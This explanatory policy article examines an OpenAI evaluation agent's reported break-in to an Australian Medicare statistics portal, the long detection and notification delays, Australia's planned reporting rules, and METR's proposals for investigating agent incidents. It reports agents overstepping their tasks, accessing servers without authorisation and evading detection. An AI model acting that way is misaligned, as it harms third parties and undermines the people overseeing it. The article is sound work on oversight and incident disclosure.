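In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian government body, it broke into a statistics portal at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It needed no account or password. OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

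Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The dates below are Australian.

| Delay | Length | Duty that could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | 54 days | Look |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September | 29 days | Tell |
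| From the email to the portal going offline on 15 September | Over 5 days | Act |

The delays mattered even though the agent apparently did little damage. The weakness it found stayed open for another 88 days, during which anyone else who discovered it could have used it too.

OpenAI found the break-in by going back through the traces of billions of evaluation and training runs, which would have been impossible if it had deleted them after 30 days. Services Australia also needed its own logs in September, when its staff checked whether the agent had done more than OpenAI described.

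Nobody had noticed anything in those logs in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

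Two organisations held evidence of the break-in for almost eight weeks, and neither knew about it. A duty to monitor evaluations as they ran might have changed this, but a duty to keep logs wouldn't have. OpenAI's newer monitors, for example, flagged a different escape in September within 15 minutes. In the Medicare case, OpenAI looked only after the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to review old runs.

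OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts" during the next 29 days, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Investigators need time, but Services Australia could have taken the portal offline before they finished. Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly.

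A 15-day deadline counted from 12 August would have required OpenAI to notify the agency by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour deadline would have required notice 26 days before OpenAI gave it. But the deadlines in the EU, California and New York probably wouldn't have applied, because nobody died, no infrastructure failed and the data didn't include patients' records. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

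The rest of the delay occurred at the agency. OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 on a Thursday morning to an address for tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They began investigating the claim on Monday, confirmed the weakness on Tuesday and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived.

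A stricter deadline for OpenAI would not have shortened this delay, because the email would still have gone to the same inbox. To shorten it, the law would have to specify where notices go and require someone there to read them promptly. Services Australia's security centre operated around the clock, and its analysts worked on the case overnight once they had it.

Detecting the break-in earlier would have saved about twice as much time as reporting it earlier. If OpenAI had met a 72-hour reporting deadline and nothing else had changed, the portal would have gone offline 62 days after the break-in instead of 88. If OpenAI had instead noticed the break-in within a day but still taken 29 days to report it, the portal would have gone offline after about 35 days. With both changes, it would have gone offline after about ten days.

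### Australia's response

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), one is to consider making it mandatory to report "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" by set deadlines. This wording would cover the Medicare break-in because it applies to what the agent did, whether or not anyone was hurt.

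Another recommendation is to explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. Australia already limits how its government may use some of the information that cyberattack victims share with it. Without similar protection, an AI developer might hesitate to report a near miss that a regulator could later use against it.

The review also suggested considering a new offence for a developer whose model causes harm, if the developer "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". This would create a duty to act, and its effect on monitoring would depend on how courts interpreted "reasonable steps". If they focused on what the company knew, stored alerts that nobody had followed up would be damaging evidence, so a company might feel safer collecting fewer alerts. If they counted monitoring as a reasonable step, a company that chose not to monitor would have a weaker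 defence.

The Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and create a regulator, but none of this is law yet. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to notify the government rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models. The government has also kept the review's full report secret, and Prime Minister Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

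### METR's proposal for independent investigations

OpenAI's email gave Services Australia enough information to find and close the weakness, but it couldn't explain why an agent asked to do research had broken into a server. On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for answering such questions. METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them.

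The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what an investigation should cover. Investigators would determine which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether agents deceived people or worked together. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, then assess whether the company's planned fixes addressed the cause.

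To do this, they would need to run the models themselves in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without some of its data, to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published a month later, was much narrower.

METR has also started a public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, with 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. A language model graded each case on how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it did to avoid detection. In 25 cases the agent did both to some degree, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

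The list shows that such behaviour occurs at several companies, but not how often. METR left out many less interesting cases of cheating that it saw in its own tests, and says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's share probably reflects how much it publishes more than how its models behave. If readers treated the list as a ranking, companies would have a reason to publish less.

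METR observes that none of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all of these cases. But an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on METR's list.

A mandatory register would have fewer gaps. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, a US senator asked OpenAI in September for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and carried out unauthorised activities. The senator could have looked up those incidents in such a register.

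### Confidentiality, security and cost

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what investigators see and publish, because transcripts can contain trade secrets, customers' data and effective methods for breaking into systems. One solution is to give a regulator the full report and the public a shorter one that notes each important omission. METR's public report on Hugging Face noted its important omissions, but there was no regulator to receive the omitted material.

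Outside investigators can also be hacked. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from that year. In one, a fault in a researcher's web application silently switched off its login check, and attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, though some sensitive model outputs were accessible in principle. An organisation that held complete transcripts from several AI companies would be a more attractive target.

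Investigators can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and leaving the data there, as METR did at OpenAI. But they then depend on the company for their tools and access, which makes it easier for the company to restrict what they find. A regulator could set the terms of access in advance, so investigators wouldn't have to negotiate them with a company during a crisis.

Cost is harder to dismiss. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In October, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, using some 7,000 specialised processors. That is at least $15 million a month, which few companies could afford. Part of the expense comes from reviewing a backlog that nobody checked at the time, though continuous monitoring would also have cost money.

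METR's proposal limits the burden by reserving deep investigations for the worst cases and using narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner. A small company whose agent deletes a folder doesn't need outside researchers and might only need to keep the trace and complete a short report that someone could compare with others.

### Who can use a disclosure

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that disclosure works when people can use the information in decisions they already make, and when those decisions give the discloser a reason to change. Los Angeles required restaurants to post hygiene grades at the entrance, where customers could see them while deciding where to eat. Restaurants with poor grades risked losing business, which gave them a reason to clean their kitchens. By contrast, most people didn't know what to do differently in response to the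 colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002.

For most of the public, a list of 44 incidents is more like a terrorism alert than a hygiene grade. It doesn't tell a business whether a particular agent is safe for its work. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was much more useful because it told the organisation about a specific weakness that it could fix. The email was also private, so a disclosure doesn't have to be public to prevent harm.

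In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that transparency can reveal wrongdoing without changing anything if those who see it can't make anyone respond. They also warn that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it. METR's researchers had both problems at OpenAI, where they had too many transcripts to read and faced limits on what they could ask. Fortune (2026) concluded that a regulator needs the power to investigate such incidents and compel companies to turn over evidence.

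Whatever its legal powers, a regulator can't obtain a log that nobody kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident reports usually leave out the information needed to find a cause, such as an agent's reasoning or browsing history. It recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and provide them to investigators on request.

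Starting with records makes practical sense, because a legislature can create a regulator next year and give it access to this year's logs, but nobody can recreate a deleted trace. Records alone aren't enough, though. In the Medicare case, the records existed from the first day and Services Australia had the power to close the portal throughout, but for most of the 88 days nobody had looked at the records and told the agency.

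Current and planned laws do more to make companies report incidents than to make them check their records for incidents. The six obligations that Australia is considering include rapid notification and managing serious risks, but don't specifically mention reviewing what agents have done. If the deadline for notification starts only when a company discovers an incident, a company that rarely checks its records will have few incidents to report. US health-privacy rules address this by treating a breach as discovered on the day that reasonable diligence would have revealed it. Under a similar rule for AI agents, OpenAI would have had to explain why it took until August to find a break-in that had been in its records since June.
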